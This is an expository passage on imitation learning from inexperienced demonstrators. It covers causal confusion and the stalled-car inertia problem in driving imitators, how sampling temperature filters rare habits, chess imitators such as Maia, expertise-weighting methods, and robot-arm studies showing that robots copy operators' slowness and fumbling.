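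Bratko then added the previous push to the inputs and recorded only whether each of the other four was positive, negative or zero. These changes gave a much clearer account of the strategy, which was to keep pushing the same way until the pole was nearly upright. Bratko chose the exact switching points by experiment, and the resulting controller moved much as Zalar had. Adding the previous push helped, but it was one of several changes.

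Asking the demonstrators would not have been enough. Zalar and another student had earlier spent about a week trying to program their own strategies, and none of the programs completed the task. They reported that some of their decisions were reflexes and that they had relied on how long a reading had kept moving in one direction, information the programs could not use.

According to *Chronos* (2026), if two histories lead to the same observation but call for different actions, no rule based on that observation alone can get both right. For example, a learner driver at a junction waits until she has looked both ways and then goes, but a forward-facing camera may record the same view before and after she looks. An imitator with only that view can copy how often she goes, but not the order of looking and going.

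A driver can also hesitate because of something in the outside world that is missing from the inputs, such as a child at the curb outside the camera's view. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that cloning cannot guarantee performance as good as the driver's in such cases.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tried to remove such gaps in a driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, including those hidden from the imitator's cameras. They stopped it from reacting to anything outside the camera view. They also made it drive more cautiously by braking for nearby visible hazards, slowing down at night and in heavy rain, and leaving more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The imitator's score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, while the demonstrator's own score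 did not change. The experiment changed visibility and caution together, so it can't separate their effects, but it shows that an imitator can benefit from caution when its sensors can detect the reason for it.

### Inputs that give away the last action

Since the previous push helped in pole balancing, an engineer might want to give every imitator its own recent history. In driving, this can lead to the inertia problem, with a car that stops and never restarts. It arises in four steps:

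1. **The recordings contain long waits.** With the five-second waits described earlier, the action is "stay" in 49 of every 50 entries where the car is standing still.
2. **Speed becomes a shortcut.** A model that gives "stay" and "go" even odds has an average log-likelihood loss of 0.69 on these entries. A model that gives "stay" a probability of 0.98 whenever the speed is zero has a loss of 0.10. Learning what ends a wait, such as a gap in traffic, can save at most that last 0.10.
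3. **The shortcut passes the usual test.** In recordings of people that the engineer held back from training, a stopped car also tends to stay stopped, so the model's predictions look good.
4. **The imitator's own actions close the loop.** Once the car stops for any reason, its speed is zero, so the model predicts "stay", which keeps the speed at zero. The human driver would have set off when the traffic cleared.

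Novices probably make this worse. If a learner driver waits nine seconds instead of five, 89 of every 90 entries are "stay", and speed predicts the action even better. The stuck car's waiting no longer has anything to do with danger, though it may look extremely cautious.

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a model mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of imitators in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which an imitator that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against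 3.38).

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* found that more training data led to more timeouts. In an unfamiliar, empty town with new weather, 4% of runs timed out when the imitator had trained on ten hours of driving, and 42% when it had trained on 100 hours. The extra hours of ordinary driving mostly added more of the common behavior, which strengthened the shortcut. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it.

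The same study compared two imitators that differed only in their random training seed. One crashed into other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop even when it was in no danger. Both had learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference in apparent caution cannot have come from the demonstrator.

The previous action may have helped Bratko partly because he deleted the time points at which none of his variables changed sign, which cut the data from 999 points to 400. In those 400, repeating the previous push would have been right only 78% of the time, so the model still had to use the pole's motion. Otter's gain from the last 20 moves is less reassuring because Kumar S measured it by predicting moves in recorded games, where the history always comes from real players. That kind of test did not reveal the problem in driving.

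As of late 2026, there is still no general fix. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and note that each case has so far needed its own solution or burdensome queries to an expert. In their case, a small module learns to correct a robot's actions from an operator's interventions. If the module receives the robot's intended action as an input, it can cancel that action and must then learn the operator's whole action from scratch, so they left that input out. With two hours of human data, their method raised the robot's success rate at inserting a socket from 10% to 53%.

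The simplest fix is to leave out history, and *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) says that using a single image is still the preferred solution. But the imitator can then find a similar shortcut in another input. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of flying robots, an imitator that no longer received its last speed command relied on its measured speed instead. Other methods keep some history. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a driving system that randomly drops past motion during training, *BPP* (2026) keeps only a few meaningful past images, and *MOON* (2026) clears a navigation system's history when an alarm suggests it has gone off course.

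The training method matters as much as the inputs. In *DriveMLP* (2026), adding the car's own state lowered one imitator's simulated driving score from 61 to 55. The same information raised the score from 79 to 90 for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, which drives in simulation and learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning exposes the planner to the consequences of stopping for too long, while behavioral cloning trains only on waits that a person ended. Some newer imitators instead rely too little on past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise, depended on past actions less than the demonstrators did.

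Driving models that use language have a related weakness. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested one such model, Senna, on matched scenes with and without a stopped vehicle ahead. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases either way, although its written output often mentioned the vehicle. Changing the input speed did affect how often it braked.

### When the operator and the policy see different things

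Novices who operate robots remotely act on what a screen shows them, which may differ from what the policy receives. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices and four experts use a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. The novices saw the hand either in its real shape, as 11 colored dots at the fingertips and joints, or as the same dots with only the thumb and index finger in color. The dots hid less of the scene than the real shape did.

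The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on sets of 100 successful demonstrations. One kind received a 3D scan of the scene and the hand's joint positions, while the other received only the positions of the 11 dots and two points on the mug. The last two columns show how often each policy placed the mug within 400 time steps.

| What the operators saw | Successful demonstrations | Policy with 3D scan | Policy with dots |
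|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots colored | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index dots colored | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real hand | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

The display that produced the most successful novice demonstrations gave the worst results with one policy and the best with the other, so how useful a demonstration was depended on both the display and the policy's inputs. Matching the inputs to the display did not guarantee better results. Giving the policy the dots did not improve results with demonstrations from novices who had seen all the dots in color, but it added almost nine points with those from novices who had seen the real hand. With six novices per display, some of these differences may come from the individuals.

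Yamaguchi and colleagues did not measure pauses, but their setup shows how the reason for a pause could be missing from a policy's input. A novice may stop because the image of the hand covers the mug. A policy that receives the positions of the fingers and the mug is not affected by this obstruction, so the pause would look arbitrary.

### What to log and what to feed in

It is sensible to log more than the imitator will use, because an engineer can drop a signal later but can't recover one that nobody recorded. The log should include:

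- **Timing.** Keep the original timestamps, even if the training data will leave out idle stretches.
- **Pressure.** Record any clock, deadline or instruction to hurry.
- **The demonstrator's view.** Save what the screen showed, including anything that blocked the view.
- **Doubt.** Give demonstrators a way to ask for help or stop, and record it as an action, as an "unsure" option does for people who label data.
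- **Reasons.** The driving data in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* include how strongly the automated demonstrator was slowing for a pedestrian, a car or a traffic light at each moment. A person could tag stops in a similar way while watching a replay, though Zalar's week of failed programs suggests treating such explanations as clues.

A reasonable starting set of inputs is the current observation plus whatever the demonstrator visibly reacted to. History is worth adding where the same view calls for different actions. The engineer should then run the imitator in a simulator with and without the history, and keep the history only if the imitator performs better with it, not merely if it predicts the recordings better.

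| What the imitator does | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | Timing is not among its outputs | Look for a time or "wait" output |
| Pauses for a similar time everywhere | Squared error has averaged short and long pauses | Compare the spread of its pauses with the demonstrators' |
| Keeps changing its mind | Its inputs do not show the current goal | Count reversals per minute for both |
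| Stops and does not restart | It relies on its own speed or last action | Give it a false speed with the same camera view |
| Brakes equally often with and without a hazard | It does not connect the hazard to braking | Test matched scenes that differ only in the hazard |

*CausalVAD* (2026) uses the false-speed check, setting a driving model's speed input to zero or to 100 meters per second.

To count stalls, a study has to define which stops are needless. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) counts a stall when the car comes to rest after covering less than half the distance the human driver did, unless the car is waiting at a stop line, another road user is blocking the path, or the human also stopped. This rule matched manual inspection in 47 of 48 cases. If the demonstrators are novices, however, the last exception would leave out every needless stop that the imitator had copied from them,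 so the imitator should be compared with a skilled driver in the same situation.

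## Which habits survive when many people are imitated at once

When an AI imitates the pooled recordings of a thousand drivers, one driver's habit of always waiting at a blind junction only adds to the percentage of times that drivers wait there. Whether the AI waits depends on that percentage and on the rule that picks its actions.

### One junction at different temperatures

Suppose 40% of novices wait at a blind junction, 35% look and go, and 25% make a mistake. There are five different mistakes at 5% each, such as stalling on the line or looking only one way. A model that minimizes the log-likelihood loss learns roughly these rates. The engineer then chooses a *temperature*, $T$, which controls how strongly the imitator favors its most probable action:

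$$q_a = \frac{p_a^{1/T}}{\sum_b p_b^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability the model gives to action $a$, and $q_a$ is the probability that the imitator takes it. The sum covers every possible action, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

At a temperature of 1, the imitator waits, goes and errs as often as the novices do. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability to get 0.16 for waiting, 0.1225 for going and 0.0025 for each mistake. Dividing these by their total, 0.295, gives 54% waiting, 42% going and 4% mistakes. As the temperature approaches zero, the imitator takes only the most common action, which is waiting.

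| What the novices do | Wait / go / err at $T=1$ | At $T=0.5$ | At $T=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% wait, 35% go, five mistakes at 5% each | 40 / 35 / 25 | 54 / 42 / 4 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 35% wait, 40% go, five mistakes at 5% each | 35 / 40 / 25 | 42 / 54 / 4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| 40% wait, 35% go, one mistake at 25% | 40 / 35 / 25 | 46 / 36 / 18 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

The five scattered mistakes nearly vanish at a temperature of 0.5 because each is rare. An equally rare precaution, such as opening the window to listen for traffic, would nearly vanish too. When all the erring drivers make the same mistake, it still makes up 18% of the imitator's actions at 0.5. If that mistake were the most common action, an imitator at a temperature of zero would make it every time.

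When novices are almost evenly split between waiting and going, a small change in their behavior can reverse the imitator's. Swapping the two shares changes the novices' behavior by only five percentage points, but an imitator that always waited at zero then never waits at zero.

So far the junction has been a single decision, but a cloned car may decide ten times a second. A lower temperature, which reduces mistakes, can then also make the car hesitate much longer. In the earlier example of five-second waits, "go" had a probability of 1 in 50 at each step when the input did not show why the wait should end. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds against going from 49:1 to 2,401:1, and the average wait from five seconds to four minutes.

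An imitator that minimizes squared error outputs a single speed, so it has no probabilities to sharpen. If we leave out the mistakes and assume that the waiting drivers stay at 0 meters per second while the others go at 6, it predicts $(0.40 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 6)/0.75 = 2.8$ meters per second. As in the earlier example, nobody demonstrated this slow roll. Adding more drivers who wait lowers the predicted speed, but it reaches 0 only if everyone waits.

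### The clean-up effect in flight simulators

Researchers noticed around 1990 that an imitator could be steadier than the person it copied. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment that showed this clean-up effect. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, and the simulator logged up to 1,000 control actions per flight. A program called C4.5 turned each pilot's log into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules such as "if the nose is level and the plane is moving, pull back on the stick".

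The clean-up came from *pruning*. A decision tree keeps splitting the data into smaller groups of similar moments. If a distracted pilot once twitched the stick in level flight, the tree may grow a small branch for that twitch. Pruning removes the branch, merges its moments with their neighbors, and assigns the merged group its most common action. This resembles sampling at a temperature of zero, because it works like a vote among one pilot's similar moments. The researchers pruned more and more until the rules could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest tree that still worked.

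Bain and Sammut report that the resulting autopilot "flies very smoothly", but some of that smoothness came from setting each control to the average of several recent values. Each imitator also learned from only one pilot, since one pilot might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator. The experiment therefore shows that one person's scattered errors can fade, but it doesn't show that errors cancel across people.

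Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, pooled recordings of 25 amateurs, some of them first-time users of a flight simulator, flying three aerobatic figures about 150 times each. Neural networks trained on these recordings flew the figures and sometimes outperformed the volunteers. Dropping the untidiest recordings helped up to a point. The best results came from keeping the tidiest 75% for one figure and the tidiest 90% for another. Each network flew only five test runs, so the exact cutoffs are uncertain.

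For the third figure, the network trained on the top 60% scored best but would start the maneuver only at about 200 knots, although the volunteers had been told that 140 was enough. The extra 60 knots appeared when the researchers selected for tidy flying, and the paper treats them as a defect, though an observer might take them for a safety margin. The scores measured the shape of the flight path, so they can't show whether any real caution survived.

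### Maia plays above its rating band

Maia, a chess program that imitates human moves, provides evidence from far more people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band. Maia doesn't look ahead. It always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of zero.

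The chess model trained on games by players rated around 1100 had a blitz rating of 1487 on Lichess, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) puts 1100-rated players at roughly the 20th percentile on the site, and the average rating in 2020 was 1525. So a model that imitated fairly weak players played almost as well as the average player.

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players". One member may overlook a threat to the queen and another a threat to a rook, but the others usually outvote them, so the committee's choices look like those of a slightly stronger individual. The predictions fit this account. Maia 1100 was best at predicting players rated around 1200, matching 50.8% of their moves, and Maia 1500 was best at predicting those around 1700, at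 52.2%.

A model that imitates many people at once still makes the mistakes they share. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) shows a position where the versions for players rated 1100 to 1400 all choose a tempting but wrong pawn move, while those for 1500 and above choose the right one. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, that exact move is Maia's top prediction for a player at that level about a quarter of the time, and blunders would not be this predictable if players erred at random.

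The model may still have learned the other blunders. Otter, the imitator that takes the clock and recent moves as inputs, picked the exact move of players rated below 1100 about half the time, but the move was among its top five 86% of the time. Kumar S attributes Otter's shortage of blunders partly to the loss, saying it gives rare events little weight. But a flexible model that minimizes the negative log-likelihood should learn rare moves at their true rate. Always choosing the top move is enough to remove most of them, so an engineer who wants the novices' rarer habits should check the model's whole distribution before retraining it.

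### When a crowd beats its best member

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove when an imitator can outperform every one of its demonstrators. Suppose $k$ demonstrators all meet the same situations equally often. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator gives each action the average of the probabilities that the demonstrators give it. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best:

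$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the behavior of demonstrator $i$, $\bar f$ is the average behavior, and $R$ is the expected reward. Lowering the temperature gets around this limit by replacing the average with something close to a majority vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does. This happens, for example, with a single demonstrator who is usually right but sometimes acts at random, or with a group whose members are each skilled in different situations and act at random elsewhere.

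The result concerns reward, which may not depend on caution. Suppose the novices at the junction get a reward of 1 for waiting or going and 0 for a mistake. The imitator averages 0.75 at a temperature of 1 and 0.96 at 0.5. At a temperature of zero it gets 1 whether it always waits or always goes. It can therefore outperform the novices without ever copying their waiting.

To test the theory, the researchers trained models called ChessFormer on Lichess games by players rated only up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded the top rating of the players it was trained on.

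Much of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by over five points in some positions. It chose the best move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. We would expect the gains to be uneven like this if novices usually play reasonably well but occasionally make large errors, and different novices make different ones.

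The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because the moves in its training games varied less from player to player. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on three datasets, and the researchers could measure diversity only in positions that came up often. A model of this size, playing without a board, may also be unable to play much above 1500, in which case the same three results would appear however diverse the players were.

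*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controls diversity by simulating people who write about a fictional world. Each person knows a fixed share of the facts and has random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 people who each knew only 20% of the facts, the imitator answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the people it imitated. The researchers warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which choosing the most common answer does not remove.

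Abreu and colleagues also study people who write mostly about what they know. An imitator can then do well despite shared misconceptions, because the well-informed supply more of the data on each topic. But similar selection could work against caution. Suppose the most cautious half of the novices who would wait at the blind junction take another road to avoid it, and so leave no recordings there. Of every 100 drivers, 80 remain, of whom 20 wait, 35 go and 25 make a mistake. Waiting falls from 40% to 25% of the recordings, and an imitator at a temperature of zero now goes every time.

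### Skill is not caution

These chess studies mostly measure skill, and a stronger player may be more or less cautious than a weaker one. A blunder can come from a gamble or from failing to see a threat. If an imitator blunders less at a low temperature, it probably makes fewer oversights, but that doesn't show that it avoids gambles.

The position also affects blunder rates. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that people blunder less as their rating rises, but that a 0.2 increase in the share of available moves that are blunders affected the blunder rate more than a 600-point difference in rating. A cautious player could therefore blunder less by steering toward quiet positions. Move-matching tests cannot detect this habit in an imitator, because they use positions that human players chose to enter.

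Draws are not clearly a better sign of caution. A careful player may settle for one, but a draw can also result from two evenly matched attacks. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) notes that draws are relatively rare in fast online games, which supply much of the training data.

Measuring risk directly would be more informative. *Risk-taking in adversarial games* introduces a way to calculate a chess move's risk, based on how much the outcome varies with the opponent's reply, and applies it to a billion online games. Chassy and Gobet (2020), in *Influence of Experts’ Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations*, compare the strategies of players from amateurs to masters and say that the link between expertise and risk-taking has received little attention.

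Both studies concern people, but an engineer could apply the same measure to an imitator by letting it play whole games at several temperatures and comparing the risk of its moves with that of its demonstrators' moves. If the demonstrators in a band make safer moves than stronger players do, and the imitator's moves are just as safe, their caution has transferred. If only its blunder rate falls, the clean-up effect is enough to explain the change. Until someone runs such a test, the chess evidence supports the general mechanism, but its effect on caution remains unmeasured.

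### Weighting people by expertise

Engineers often want to keep the expert's skill and drop the novice's mistakes. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED, which needs to know who made each recording but not how skilled they are. It assumes that everyone imperfectly follows one ideal policy, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

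Here $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that person $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $\rho_i$ is that person's expertise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. A person with an expertise of 0.7 follows the ideal policy 70% of the time and picks an action at random otherwise. Training finds the ideal policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most probable.

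This formula has no term for a novice who is reliably more careful than an expert. To show what happens when such novices are imitated, this example combines equal numbers of recordings from novices and experts. The novices wait 40% of the time, go 35% of the time and make each of five mistakes 5% of the time. The experts wait 20% of the time and go 80% of the time. The table shows what each method would learn from these recordings, at a temperature of 1 and with unlimited data.

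| Method | Wait | Go | Err | Wait, if the experts never wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone everyone together | 30% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Fit ILEED's formula | 32% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone the experts only | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone with a skill label, set to "novice" | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40% |

When the experts sometimes wait, ILEED removes the mistakes and keeps the waiting. If the experts never wait, the best fit treats waiting as another random error. It estimates the novices' expertise at 0.24, down from 0.63, and learns a policy that never waits.

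That result assumes the method estimates expertise from this junction alone. In most of their experiments, Beliaev and colleagues give each person one expertise level for all situations. If the novices' behavior elsewhere sets their level at 0.65, the policy waits 17% of the time even if the experts never do. Weighting by expertise therefore doesn't always remove novices' caution, but that caution is most likely to be lost where only novices show it.

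ILEED has a similar problem with actions such as speed and steering, for which it represents low expertise as a wider spread around the ideal policy's values. It therefore models a novice who consistently drives two meters per second slower than the experts as an erratic driver.

The published tests measure success, not caution. In one, a robot arm had to place a square nut on a rod after learning from six operators, two in each of three skill groups. ILEED succeeded 46.7% of the time when trained on only the worst two operators, compared with 39.3% for a standard cloning method. With the best two, the rates were 72.7% and 66.0%, and with all six, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. ILEED therefore helped least when it had the most differences in skill to exploit, though each figure averages only three training runs.

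*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses ILEED's assumption that errors are random by treating each person's recordings as a mixture of an optimal policy and a suboptimal one, which can have consistent habits of its own. A classifier first learns to guess who took each action in each situation. Each action then gets a score, the estimated probability that it came from the optimal policy, which is higher for actions more typical of skilled people. The method re-estimates each person's skill from the scores and repeats. A few answers from an expert identify which policy is the optimal one. Finally, a new system practices the task with a reward based on these scores.

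This method handles structured mistakes better, but it may be worse at preserving structured caution. Suppose the experts at the junction follow the optimal policy throughout, waiting 20% of the time. For any novice skill level that fits the rates above, waiting then scores between 0.33 and 0.48, and going scores at least 0.70. A system rewarded by these scores would learn to go. Pan and colleagues report strong results with demonstrators of widely varying quality, but a score based on who takes an action can't distinguish a novice's bad habit from a precaution that experts no longer need. The imitator may still need that precaution if its reactions or sensors are worse than an expert's.

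### Telling the imitator whom to imitate

Conditioning keeps everyone's data but labels it by skill, so the engineer can choose a level later. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the nine separate versions of Maia with one model that receives both players' ratings. The model matched 53.3% of moves on average across three skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best single version of Maia. Most of the gain came from stronger players. In the weakest group, it matched 51.7% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia 1100.

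Maia-2's predictions also change more smoothly with skill. The probability it gives to the correct move rises steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original versions. Tang and colleagues suggest that players may become more or less cautious against a stronger opponent. This is one reason the model receives the opponent's rating, but they do not test for caution separately.

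Its successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of moves (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). The model represents each rating as a blend of two lists of learned numbers, one for a very weak player and one for a player far stronger than any human. Changing the rating therefore moves the model's input along a straight line, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out.

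A single rating can't separate caution from error. Setting it to "novice" reproduces the novices' waiting along with their mistakes, and setting it to "expert" removes both. Lowering the temperature at the novice setting helps if waiting is common and the mistakes are scattered, but it doesn't help with mistakes that novices share. In the junction example, a temperature of 0.5 gives 54% waiting and 4% mistakes.

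Setting the model to a low rating also doesn't recreate a novice's lack of knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every skill setting. Retraining only the model's last layer to choose the best moves raised its accuracy at settings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%.

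The model had evidently kept much of the information it needed to find the better move. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that it could already solve at a higher setting, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has such knowledge whenever it makes a novice mistake. But it does suggest that an imitator set to "novice" may hesitate because of the label rather than the difficulty of the position. Its caution would then be a poor guide to where the imitator itself is likely to fail.

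A better approach might be to condition on two measurements, ability ($d'$) and the threshold for raising an alarm ($\beta$), and ask for high ability and a low $\beta$. This would work best if some demonstrators combine the two, as the younger radiologists who routinely read mammograms did. Otherwise the model would have to extrapolate to a kind of person absent from its training data.

Keeping track of individuals also helps. Maia Chess reports that further training on one player's games raised the match rate to as much as 65%, so people have stable habits that their rating doesn't capture. A driver who waits at every blind junction is consistent in her own recordings, even if few other drivers wait. If the log includes an anonymous identifier for each driver, the engineer can find such drivers, check whether their waiting reflects caution, and train an imitator on their driving at those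 junctions.

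## What robots copy from inexperienced operators

Robots that imitate inexperienced operators copy the operators' mistakes as well as their slowness. Chess programs that imitate weak players make fewer mistakes than those players do, but robots have not shown this improvement so far.

The most direct evidence comes from Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They trained nearly a thousand policies on robot demonstrations from robomimic, a public collection recorded by people of different skill levels, and measured how long each policy took.

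### Slow operators produce slow policies

Six people recorded robomimic's demonstrations by remotely steering a simulated robot arm. The dataset labels two of them "Better" (experienced), two "Okay" and two "Worse" (inexperienced). Guo, Ren and colleagues compared the experienced pair with the inexperienced pair. Each person had recorded 50 demonstrations of each of two tasks, Square and Can. Square is the nut-and-rod task on which Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED. In Can, the arm lifts a can out of one bin and puts it in a smaller one.

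On the Square task, the inexperienced operators' demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average as the experienced operators'. Thirteen of the inexperienced operators' 100 demonstrations ran past 25 seconds, the time limit that robomimic sets for policies, and none of the experienced operators' did.

Each policy learned through behavior cloning. Twenty times a second, it received the positions of the gripper and the objects and combined five bell curves into a probability distribution over movements. The policy could therefore represent a fast and a slow movement as separate options, whereas a model that minimizes squared error would average them. Its memory covered at most half a second, so it could not track how long the robot had been still.

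The researchers ran each policy from 100 starting positions for up to 200 seconds and noted when it first succeeded. That let them apply any shorter time limit afterwards. With 100 demonstrations of Square, the policies succeeded this often:

| Operators imitated | Within 25 seconds | Within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 55% | 57% |
| Half experienced, half inexperienced | 38% | 47% |
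| Inexperienced | 35% | 52% |

At 25 seconds, the policies that imitated inexperienced operators were behind mostly because some of them needed more time to finish the task. Extra time barely helped the policies that imitated experienced operators, because they had either finished by then or would never finish.

Some runs were late because the arm had dropped the nut and picked it up again. To exclude these accidents, the researchers also looked only at runs that succeeded with a single grasp. The inexperienced group's policies took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as the experienced group's (uncertainty range 1.84 to 2.06). In the demonstrations, the ratio was 1.74 (1.57 to 1.91). The ranges overlap, so the difference in pace was about as large in the policies as in the demonstrations.

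Pauses accounted for little of the inexperienced operators' slowness, which came mainly from slower movement. When Guo, Ren and colleagues removed every step in which the gripper moved at less than two centimeters per second, the ratio of demonstration lengths fell only from 1.93 to 1.81.

Diffusion policies, a different kind of imitator, gave a similar result when trained on the same demonstrations. Those that imitated inexperienced operators succeeded in 62% of runs within 25 seconds and 75% within 100 seconds. Policies that imitated experienced operators reached 75% and 76%, so the gap nearly disappeared with more time.

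The gap remained on Can even with more time. With 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators, the original type of policy succeeded in about 71% of runs within 25 seconds and 78% within 100, whereas the experienced group's policies reached 93% within 25 seconds. By the researchers' measure, one experienced demonstration on Square was worth 1.55 inexperienced ones at the 25-second limit and 1.11 at 100 seconds. On Can, it was worth 1.88 and 1.61. Taking too long therefore accounts for less than half of what the inexperienced operators did worse on Can.

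### The mistakes carry over as well

Guo, Ren and colleagues tracked contact between the gripper and the nut at every step, so slowness and mistakes can be compared. They counted a pause when the gripper stayed below two centimeters per second for at least half a second. The policies in this table trained on 100 demonstrations and had 100 seconds per run.

| On Square | Experienced people | Policies imitating them | Inexperienced people | Policies imitating them |
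|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in pauses | 3–4% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| Grasped the nut more than once | 2% | 9% | 19% | 27% |
| Lost the nut, then grasped it again | 1% | 4% | 7% | 7% |

The inexperienced operators lost the nut or grasped it more than once in 38 of their 100 demonstrations, compared with nine for the experienced operators. Policies trained on their demonstrations copied this fumbling and also paused far more than the operators did. The comparison of pauses is loose because every demonstration ended in success, while the policies' figures include failed runs in which an arm may have stood still until time ran out.

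More data did not reliably reduce pauses or repeated grasps. On Square, as the number of demonstrations from inexperienced operators rose from 24 to 100, the share of time the policies spent paused rose from 16% to 22%, and the share of runs with a repeated grasp rose from 25% to 27%. On Can, as demonstrations rose from 26 to 100, the share of time spent paused fell from 18% to 8%, while the share of runs with a repeated grasp stayed at 7% or 8%.

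The clean-up effect may be missing here partly because a chess program starts each move from a board position that people reached, whereas a robot that closes its gripper a few millimeters off has to continue from there. A rare blunder in chess is also outnumbered by one popular good move, while fumbling with a nut is a long series of slightly wrong movements, none of which is clearly the minority choice.

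The two inexperienced operators also differed from each other. One spent 5% of the time in pauses, no more than one of the experienced operators did, and lost or regrasped the nut in 24 of 50 demonstrations. The other paused for 11% of the time and lost or regrasped the nut in 14 of 50. The researchers trained policies on 40 demonstrations from each person alone. At the 25-second limit, 2.53 demonstrations from the first operator were worth one from an average experienced operator, compared with 1.41 from the second. The policies that imitated these two people were about equally slow, with median success times of 18.5 and 18.8 seconds.

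The operator who paused more made fewer slips and produced more useful data. A comparison of two people proves nothing about pauses in general, but it is a reason not to discard a person's demonstrations just because they contain many pauses.

### Mixing the two groups costs extra

Demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced operators were worth less when pooled than their separate values predicted. At the 25-second limit on Square, 50 experienced and 50 inexperienced demonstrations should have been worth $50 + 50/1.55 \approx 82$ experienced ones, but the mixed set performed about as well as 73 experienced ones. On average, the mixed set needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted, and this excess stayed almost the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. On Can, the excess was 9%.

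With 100 demonstrations, replacing half of the inexperienced operators' demonstrations with skilled ones made the policies do worse within 100 seconds (47%, against 52% for policies that imitated inexperienced operators alone). This did not happen with 24 demonstrations.

Guo, Ren and colleagues first tested whether the length of the slow demonstrations explained the excess. Standard training draws short sequences from anywhere in the data, so in an even mixture the slow demonstrations supplied 66% of the training material. They retrained the policies so that every demonstration counted equally, and the excess hardly changed (14% against 15%).

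A better explanation may be that the groups move at different speeds. With the gripper in the same place above the same nut, one person moves on quickly and another slowly, and nothing in the policy's input shows whose pace to follow. A policy could therefore switch between the two within a single run. The researchers consider their result consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly. If it is right, telling the policy who made each demonstration, or how fast that person works, should reduce the problem.

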